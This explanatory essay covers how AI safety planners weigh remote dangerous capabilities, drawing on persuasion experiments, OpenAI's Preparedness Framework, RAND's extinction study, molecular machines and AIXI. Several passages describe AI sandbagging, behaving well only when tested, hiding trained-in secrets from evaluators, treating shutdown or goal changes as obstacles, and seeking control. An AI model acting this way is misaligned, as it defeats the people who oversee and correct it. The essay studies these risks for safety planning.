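# When remote possibilities deserve attention in planning for dangerous capabilities of advanced AI

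## What a remote possibility is and what a plan can do about it

Planning for dangerous capabilities is the part of AI safety in which developers and governments decide ahead of time how to respond if an AI system becomes able to do something that could cause severe harm, or to help a person do it. Some of these dangers already exist, such as criminals using AI systems to help them break into computers, but others have never been seen. A remote possibility is a harmful outcome that nothing known rules out, but that people judge unlikely or far beyond present systems. There are too many remote possibilities to prepare for them all, so planners have to choose which ones to address.

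One remote possibility is an AI system that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and a company that builds AI today has to decide whether to prepare for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), wrote in October 2023 that he expected "superhuman persuasion" well before AI was superhuman at general intelligence, in a post that Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, but removed it in April 2025. Fourteen months later, researchers reported that AI systems had beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds. The removal was a mistake only if this experiment bears on the danger that OpenAI had been tracking, and it may not.

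### Three questions that people run together

"Could AI do that?" can mean at least three things: whether anything known rules the outcome out, whether a system of a given level of ability could bring it about, and how likely it is to happen. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another.

Only logic, physics or some very well established fact can rule out an outcome. It helps to consider the idealised limit, an imagined system whose abilities are bounded only by logic, physics or a mathematical definition. A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could still fall well short of this limit. For persuasion, the limit might be a machine that finds the most convincing possible series of messages for any listener and any claim.

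The limit persuader succeeds only as often as the best possible conversation would. If that conversation would bring a certain listener round to a certain claim one time in five, the machine succeeds one time in five, and it fails with a listener who never opens the message. Whether it could persuade "almost anyone of almost anything" therefore depends on people as much as on machines, and nobody has measured how persuadable people are by the best possible arguments. Nothing known rules the outcome out, but that doesn't show how likely it is, because the same is true of events with a chance of one in two and one in a billion.

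An intermediate level is the set of abilities of a system that somebody could build on the way to the limit, with its particular strengths, weaknesses and resources. It is easier to find out what a system at a given level could do, because some of the levels already exist. For persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-measured example, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

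The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI systems did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

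The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. When the researchers asked many of the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

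This ability is real and rather striking, but it is weaker than the one in the original question. About half of the opponents remained unconvinced after talking with some of the strongest available systems about ordinary policy topics, and most of the change in opinion wore off. A planner who reads "AI out-persuades experts" as "AI can persuade almost anyone" has mistaken an intermediate level of ability for one much nearer the limit.

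The likelihood of harm also depends on whether somebody builds the system and uses it for harm, whether it reaches its audience, and whether existing defences fail. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli looked for effects outside the laboratory and found very few. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of the people it targeted replied.

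Even if every voter who replied moved by the full 12.9 points that AI achieved in the laboratory, the average shift across everyone the campaign targeted would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.22 points on a 100-point scale. If the effect then faded to 1.9 points, as it did in the follow-up, about 0.03 points would remain. The same ability that wins easily against champion debaters has almost no effect here because so few of the targeted voters reply.

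Some of the field evidence is weaker than this. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in those elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI, and a national vote has many causes. The low reply rate doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies to strangers texting voters. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to open a chatbot every week, so whoever controls what that chatbot argues for already has their attention.

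Even careful work can confuse the three questions. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) places present AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, lower than the experiments alone would suggest. The main reason is that AI seems to have had so little influence in the world. If persuasion means influencing someone who has agreed to talk, this inference treats poor reach as evidence of poor skill. But Linch's definition also includes seizing attention and building relationships, and by that definition a system that nobody listens to is a poor persuader. The disagreement with the experimenters is therefore partly about what "persuasion" means.

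### Five things a planner can do

Once a possibility is on the table, a planner has five responses open. OpenAI supplies an example of each, or something close to one.

1. Set the possibility aside and record the reason. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of April 2025, moved persuasion out of the framework and named the places where the company would deal with it instead: its written rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.
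2. Watch for signs. The planner measures each new system and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must take stated measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this to biological and chemical weapons, to cyberattacks and to AI that speeds up AI research.
3. Research it. Where nobody yet knows how to measure a danger, the work is to find out, and to write a threat model: a description of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and with which resources. OpenAI put "sandbagging" here, which is an AI system performing worse on a safety test than it could.
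4. Prepare safeguards, so that they exist before a system needs them. Under the same framework, a model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon may not go on release until protections against misuse are in place.
5. Stop development, wholly or in part, until safeguards catch up. For its highest thresholds, called Critical, OpenAI wrote the instruction "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

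OpenAI has used a partial version of the last response. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while other work continued, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

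A plan can combine the five responses. A developer can research a danger while watching for it, and OpenAI's tracked categories combine watching with preparing. The responses require very different amounts of resources, which is why developers write rules for choosing among them. Setting a possibility aside requires the least, but it deserves more care than it usually gets. It is a reasonable decision, and unavoidable for most possibilities, but without a written reason nobody can notice when it is out of date. Suppose a planner in 2025 had set persuasion aside because AI was no better at it than skilled people. That reason stopped being true in June 2026. If the planner had instead written that reach limits the harm more than skill does, the reason would still have held after the experiments and the midterms, and the planner would know to watch how many people take political advice from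 chatbots.

OpenAI's decision drew objections at the time. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, speaking to Fortune (2025), saw it as a shift in approach that might leave persuasion to society and regulators instead of treating it as a core category of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of things to research. He also argued more broadly that a developer who defends only against moves it can describe in detail is bound to fail, because a capable system may find one that nobody described. This seems right as a warning against treating a short list of dangers as complete. It's less help in choosing what to do, because a planner needs some idea of how a harm would come about to tell which safeguard would prevent it.

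### Two errors, and why waiting does not avoid both

A planner can miss a real danger or spend effort on one that isn't real. The first mistake can let the harm happen. For scale, OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the order of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Guarding against an unreal danger wastes money and staff time, and the safeguards also get in the way of good uses of AI, such as helpful persuasion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, an effect still present two months later. A rule against AI changing people's minds would have blocked this benefit too. The report also warns that efforts to minimise manipulation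 could make AI less useful for teaching.

Any rule that makes one of these errors rarer tends to make the other more common. How to trade them off depends on the size and probability of each loss. Expected value combines the two by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and summing the results. Planners may be tempted to postpone the decision until they know the facts instead.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", and the review's introduction adds that such measures may even do harm. But waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".

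Every safeguard has a lead time, which is how long it takes to build and put in place. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system for detecting covert AI persuasion campaigns takes eighteen months to build, and that conclusive evidence of the danger appears six months before the first serious harm. A planner who waits for that evidence before starting will finish the system a year after the harm. Waiting is safe only if the warning period is longer than the lead time, and planners don't know how much warning they will get of a danger nobody has seen.

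Evidence also goes out of date. In a February 2026 review of work published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues described AI as at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, with little evidence from real settings. By June, AI's persuasiveness had been tested against world champions, partly using newer models. A planner who waits for the science to settle will usually get evidence about last year's systems. Tests have also become less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models now more often distinguish them from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

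For some dangers, the only conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

Waiting can still be useful. The evidence on persuasion has moved in both directions since Altman's post. AI now beats experts at persuading people in conversation, which is worse than many people expected. But the effect mostly fades within a year, and the campaign chatbots of 2026 mostly went unanswered. A company that had imposed heavy restrictions in 2023 to guard against an irresistible persuader would have prepared for something quite unlike the systems that arrived.

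Planners have five choices, so the dilemma is less severe than it would be if they could only act in full or do nothing. Research and monitoring demand little compared with halting development, and they can make it possible to respond in time. If early research cuts the remaining work on the detection system from eighteen months to six, the same six months of warning is just enough. This is a reason to start the less demanding responses well before the evidence could justify the drastic ones, at least for possibilities that somebody can describe clearly enough to research.

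A planner therefore starts by stating the possibility so that evidence could count for or against it, then chooses the level of capability to reason about, and then decides whether to plan as if the uncertain parts will turn out as badly as possible. After that, the planner estimates the probability, decides how much weight to give that estimate, and chooses among the five responses.

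## Stating a possibility so that it can be tested

The claim "a superintelligence could do it" can't be tested, because a believer can answer any failure by a present system by saying that a superintelligence would have succeeded, and a doubter can answer any success by saying that causing the actual harm would be much harder. To make the claim testable, a planner turns it into a threat model, which sets out the chain of steps from a particular AI system to the harm. For each step, the planner lists the resources needed (knowledge, computing power, materials, money, time, other people's help) and whatever would stop it.

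The claim that an AI system could swing a national election by talking to voters depends on a series of steps. Somebody has to give the system this aim, or it has to develop the aim by itself. It needs a way to contact voters, and they have to reply. The conversations have to change their minds, the change has to last until they vote, and nobody can shut the operation down before then. The persuasion experiments and the campaign's low reply rate provide evidence about several of these steps. But they don't show how long such an operation would go unnoticed, and a planner can easily overlook that gap until somebody writes the step down.

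A harm can usually come about through more than one chain of steps. Showing that it is possible requires showing that every step in at least one chain works. Blocking one necessary step breaks that chain, but the harm may still be possible through another.

### How far intelligence loosens each obstacle

A smarter system gets past some obstacles easily and others not at all. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, used an idea from economics to think about this. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little when there are no spare planes. Amodei proposed treating intelligence the same way and asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The answer is the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more gets done when intelligence increases slightly and everything else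 stays the same.

Amodei applied the question to AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to wait for cells to grow. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins its discussion of AI's risks by specifying the same level of ability. A chain of steps also needs a specified level of ability, since a step that stops one system may not stop another.

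**Physical law** sets limits that stay the same however clever the designer is. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A designer can only look for a plan that stays within these limits.

**Computational limits** are easier to overcome for some tasks than for others. In quantum mechanics, a complete description of 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer will ever store that list. But physicists use approximations to get useful answers about much larger systems, so a limit on one method is not a limit on all methods.

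Some processes may be predictable only by running them, a property the physicist Stephen Wolfram called "computational irreducibility". His standard example is a row of black and white cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. Nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle cell after a billion updates with much less work than running them all. A faster computer finishes the updates sooner but doesn't reduce their number. Nobody has proved that a shortcut doesn't exist, though, so a planner should be careful about calling a process irreducible just because people have failed to find one.

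Missing data can stop even a very intelligent system. Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. But a lack of insight can look like a lack of data. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, yet nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes.

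**Time and manufacturing** constrain a project less when thinking is faster, but past a certain point, reducing the number of experiments matters much more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project needs 40 rounds of experiment, one after another, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory. That makes 160 weeks. If the thinking goes 100 times faster, the project still takes 40 × (2 + 0.02), or about 81 weeks, and infinitely fast thinking would save less than one week more. But if better judgement also cuts the number of rounds to ten, the project takes about 20 weeks at the same speed of thinking.

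**Access and permission** cover laws, locks, passwords, budgets and people who have to agree. Amodei counts these among the limits on a well-behaved AI, which wouldn't break the law to cure a disease faster. A planner worried about harm can't assume good behaviour, and has to ask how well each barrier would hold against a system that is good at persuasion or hacking.

Amodei adds that an obstacle that holds in the short run can weaken later, for instance if someone invents a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires animal experiments. Each obstacle on a planner's list therefore needs a date.

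A LessWrong commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei imagines AI staying a bit above the best humans for five to ten years, without arguing that progress would stop there. In a footnote, Amodei does expect AI to help build more powerful AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because of decreasing returns to intelligence. He is guessing how quickly those returns fall, and reasonable people can guess differently. A much smarter system would probably need fewer experiments and find better approximations, but the speed of light would still limit it.

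### Limits on prediction

Some steps depend on predicting what will happen. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes how chaos limits prediction for any intelligence that obeys the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it takes d × log₂(E/e) days to reach a size E that ruins the forecast.

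The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about twenty. After roughly ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than the historical average for the place. Better instruments can extend this period somewhat, but quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms limits how small the starting error can be.

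Chaotic systems can still be predictable in some ways. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year can still say how rainy that month usually is, although in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also point out that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over a long time. They acknowledge that whether chaos in neurons matters for the brain as a whole is partly an unsolved question.

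Two forum replies to the essay narrow the argument considerably. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that a capable planner would produce plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Another, on the mirror site GreaterWrong, granted that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but called such a forecast a crazy thing to expect.

The replies seem right about most plans, and breaking a plan into steps makes it possible to check whether they apply to it. A plan that needs a particular guard to leave a particular door open at a certain minute next month depends on a forecast that chaos may prevent. But a chatbot that reads each answer before choosing its next message needs to predict only a few seconds ahead, and a campaign aimed at a million voters needs to predict only their average behavior.

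### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists on the wartime project to build the atomic bomb faced the remote possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that this fusion would release enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote out the case against this at Los Alamos in August 1946, a year after the first test. It is unclear how closely their case follows the reasoning that the physicists relied on before the test.

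They began by restating the fear as a condition. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked knowledge. They gave each nucleus a target area of two barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics), as though every collision caused a reaction. Measurements with neutrons fired at nitrogen had peaked at around an eighth of a barn, one-sixteenth of the assumed value. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank in very hot air.

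The physicists also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air. They calculated that heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to the most worrying temperature would take the complete fission of about a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. They expected at most 1% of the energy to do so. The first atomic bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram. In a larger sphere, the escaping light would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

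Yet the paper did not say it was impossible for the reaction to spread. It called this "unreasonable to expect", left open some "less simple mode of burning" that it hadn't analysed, and called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. This wording allows for both a chain of events that nobody had thought of and a mistake in the calculation.

In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked what would have to be different for a planet to burn. They found that the oceans would need twenty times more deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily), and that somebody would have to set off a 20-million-megaton explosion. This is more useful than a simple no, because anyone can see how far the world is from meeting those conditions.

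The method worked because every version of the feared outcome depended on the same energy balance, and physicists understood most of the terms in it. Claims about what an AI system could do rarely depend on a single condition like this.

### RAND's attempt to refute its own claim

The research institute RAND tried something similar for the claim that AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes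 the findings of the full study at length.

| Route | What stands in the way | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some 12,000 warheads are too few to reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way to extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities survive, and the AI has to go on acting after society collapses | Could not tell whether it is a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out |
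| Gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide | Somebody has to make a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped | A true extinction threat, but unclear what AI would add |

Human extinction would be very hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to four thousand, the disease could spare only one person in two million.

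RAND's team also listed four things that an AI would need on any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer wrote that an AI lacking any one of them would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. This list may be the most useful part of the study, because a planner can check new systems for each item.

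The hypothesis itself was less useful because it says "conclusively". A scenario that the researchers merely couldn't rule out doesn't refute it, so its survival is weak evidence of safety. The researchers called the gas scenario a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods. A pathogen might not need to be as lethal, for example, if nuclear strikes followed in the places where people survived. Examining each method separately can therefore understate the overall risk.

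The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers to humanity's survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an advanced AI is not confined to three routes, and that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in this way could then kill everyone else over any length of time.

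This is a real gap in RAND's analysis, which counts survivors but barely addresses who would be in charge of them. But the Observatory's own argument is missing a step. Germany already had an army in the country when it bombed Rotterdam, so the 1,150 deaths show only what it took to finish a conquest that was under way. The Observatory suggests that an AI could get the equivalent of that army by stealing money, hiring people and manipulating what the public believes. Each of these steps could be investigated, but the Dutch example isn't evidence for any of them.

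### Designing molecular machines with little experiment

Arguments about AI risk often involve molecular machines, devices built atom by atom that might be stronger than living cells and able to copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, uses these machines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do to kill everyone. In his scenario, the system designs the machines mostly by thinking, gets an unsuspecting person to combine made-to-order biological parts, and uses the result to build something much tougher.

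The best-known criticism is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* by titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist. ("Diamondoid" means built from carbon in a diamond-like structure.) The author works on simulations at this scale, claims no special expertise in molecular machines, and consulted Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about the experimental side. In a later exchange, titotal stressed that the post examined one proposed method and was not meant to refute AI risk as a whole.

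Drexler's case is strong on physical law. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to instructions, so physics clearly permits machines of this size. But ribosomes don't establish that a dry, diamond-like machine could do the same job in the open air. Another critique, *Grey goo is unlikely*, examines ways such a machine might differ from life and still be superior. For example, a microscopic machine couldn't melt its building material as most 3D printers do, which rules out that design but not others. Large temperature differences don't last at that scale. The time heat takes to leak away shrinks with the square of the distance, so heat escapes from an object a thousand times smaller about a million times faster.

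Exact simulation of a machine with millions of atoms is hopeless, but this may not help the critics, because a superintelligence might choose stiff, regular parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate. Drexler made a similar argument about proteins in 1981. A designer doesn't have to predict how every natural protein folds, only to find some that fold predictably, just as a planner can avoid plans that depend on chaotic systems. Protein designers have since shown that he was right about proteins.

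The critics' strongest objection is the lack of data. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, learned from about 170,000 structures that people had determined by experiment over several decades, so it does not prove, as some people claim, that intelligence can replace laboratory work. Nobody has a comparable archive for diamond-like machines, because nobody has built such machines. Approximate simulations could fill part of the gap, but somebody would have to check them against experiments.

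The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of proponents, describes a factory that might fit on a desk. It would take in natural gas, propane or acetylene, along with electricity and cooling, and turn out large products with every atom in place. The description covers what the factory would do once it existed, but not the hard step, which is building the first one with tools that can't place every atom. Yudkowsky's chain includes that step, with biological parts as the first tools, but it lacks evidence that soft, wet machines can build hard, dry ones.

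A machine that copies itself outdoors also has to find its materials there. *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid such shortages by using only elements that are plentiful in air and water, such as carbon and nitrogen, but then their designer couldn't use any others.

Access and permission probably offer the least protection, because current systems are already good at persuading people who are willing to talk. They are also the easiest protections for defenders to strengthen, for instance by having companies that sell custom DNA check what they are making and for whom.

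The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many rounds of experiment a very capable designer would need. Yudkowsky expects very few, and critics expect many. In the invented project above, cutting the rounds from forty to ten shortened the work from a year and a half to five months.

Supporters of an idea may mistake "not ruled out" for "feasible", and critics may mistake "I cannot see how" for "impossible". Drexler's calculations, if correct, show that certain machines would work once built, but they are little evidence that anyone could build them starting from today's tools. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine assembling molecules would need fingers too fat and too sticky for the job, and Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Smalley's objection applied only to machines with fingers. A smarter designer might also find a route that neither man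 had considered, but nobody can test that possibility until somebody describes the route.

A planner could state the possibility as a claim that an AI system with the budget of a large laboratory could produce a working, self-copying machine with no living parts in ten or fewer rounds of experiment. Evidence can count for or against this claim long before anyone builds such a machine. If AI systems still need dozens of rounds to design a new enzyme, where data are plentiful, ten rounds for a diamond-like machine looks very optimistic. If they start designing enzymes correctly on the first attempt, missing data is becoming less of an obstacle, and the planner should look next at materials with less data.

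## What follows from arguments about the limit of capability

A testable claim about an AI system has to specify how capable the system is. A planner can reason about today's systems, about systems a few years ahead, or about the idealised limit of capability. A limit argument derives a conclusion about AI risk from what a system at or near that limit would do. Many of the best-known warnings about AI are limit arguments, which is one reason many people who build AI distrust them.

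### Why anyone reasons from the limit

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described this divide in his 2022 series of posts *More Is Different for AI*. People who take the "Engineering" approach start from problems that AI systems already have, including mild ones that may get worse. People who take the "Philosophy" approach think about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no current system could carry out. The most famous is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

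The engineers and the philosophers both think that AI systems with the wrong objectives are a serious problem, but the engineers point to Facebook's recommendations and the philosophers to the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They disagree about self-driving cars. The philosophers expect more data to fix most of the cars' errors, and worry more about tasks where people couldn't supply the right answers even in principle.

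Reasoning from the limit is simple, because an ideal system has no quirks to study. The conclusions also don't depend on today's designs, so they may still hold if something else replaces neural networks. And thought experiments can reveal failures that no existing system shows. For example, a system that wants to escape human control and is clever enough to recognise a test will behave well during the test. A researcher who studies only systems too weak to recognise tests will never see this failure.

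Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side. He changed his mind partly because AI systems had repeatedly gained new kinds of ability just from getting bigger, which extending existing trends would not have predicted. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, he recommends comparing future AI with several "anchors", meaning things that resemble it in some way. Present systems are the obvious anchor, but they lack abilities that later ones will have. Humans are another, because AI may next gain abilities that people have and it lacks, but the comparison tempts people to imagine AI as a person. He values his third anchor, a perfect optimiser, because it so often contradicts the other two.

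Steinhardt also thinks that people who rely on this third anchor tend to be too pessimistic, because they pay too little attention to how neural networks behave. Networks often generalise in natural ways, researchers can look inside them, and training changes them gradually. Thought experiments tend to get details wrong. Early ones imagined a single AI far ahead of every other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous spread of abilities.

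*Anchor Weights for ML* gives present systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments 2. It calls a ratio of 5 to 1 between present systems and thought experiments indefensible in either direction. These weights are one person's judgement, and a commenter replied that it was hard to give any without a more specific question. That seems right, because a limit argument might deserve a lot of weight on whether a danger can exist and almost none on when it will arrive.

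### A mathematical ideal

People who argue from the limit often leave the limit itself vague. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives it an exact definition. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

| Symbol | Meaning |
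|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get |
| E | All environments that follow computable rules and in which the total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
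| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and a complicated one that takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that collects half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one scores 0.0625, or 64 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

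AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by assuming it could be in any environment in E, and assigns simpler environments higher probability. It updates these probabilities after each observation, evaluates every possible future, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

This makes AIXI the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter give an example. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but this man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, also notes that AIXI doesn't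 achieve the highest reward in every environment.

The ideal shows that general intelligence can have a precise meaning without reference to people, and that nothing in this definition makes the human level a natural stopping point. However, no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

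Planners also can't use the score to tell where real systems stand. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would do in complex environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg (2011) began looking for a practical test and noted that building one isn't straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true score gradually.

The ideal itself also depends on a choice of basic computer, or "universal Turing machine", because the length of the shortest program depends on which machine the program is for. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledged this but predicted that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, showed that some choices make AIXI misbehave drastically. If one machine defines AIXI and a suitably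 different one defines the score, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. So even "the most intelligent possible agent" depends on an assumption about which worlds are likely, and a planner who hears what an ideal agent would do should ask what the speaker has assumed about its world.

### The case for planning from the limit

Bostrom supplied two of the main ideas behind the modern case. One is that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The other is that most final goals give a system reasons to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and its own continued operation. The starkest version of the case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He and his colleague Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The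 Problem*, a shorter statement of the case from the same year, was written independently of the book, though Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it.

MIRI begins by arguing that AI won't stop at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human in three days. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

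The next step in the argument is that a system has to keep pursuing the same target as obstacles come up if it is to finish a long and difficult project. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which constantly changes its plans but always plays to win. A system that does this in the real world will treat people who try to change its goal or switch it off as obstacles too. It will also seek resources that people need to live.

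This would be harmless if developers could choose the goal reliably, but MIRI thinks they can't. Natural selection "trained" humans to have descendants, and humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to good food but now leads them to junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI similar substitutes for the goals its developers intended. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively soon.

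MIRI considers it necessary to plan from the limit of capability, because many of the problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Tests of an AI that has no chance of taking control don't show what it would do if it had one, just as giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching doesn't show whether they would abuse real power.

MIRI cites early signs, including a January 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which an AI given secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluation. MIRI describes the AI's scheming as incompetent, and warns that such clumsiness makes people dismiss the danger too soon. The experiment is useful evidence that secrecy can survive testing, but much weaker evidence about how often such behaviour would arise by itself, because the experimenters put the secret there.

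### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

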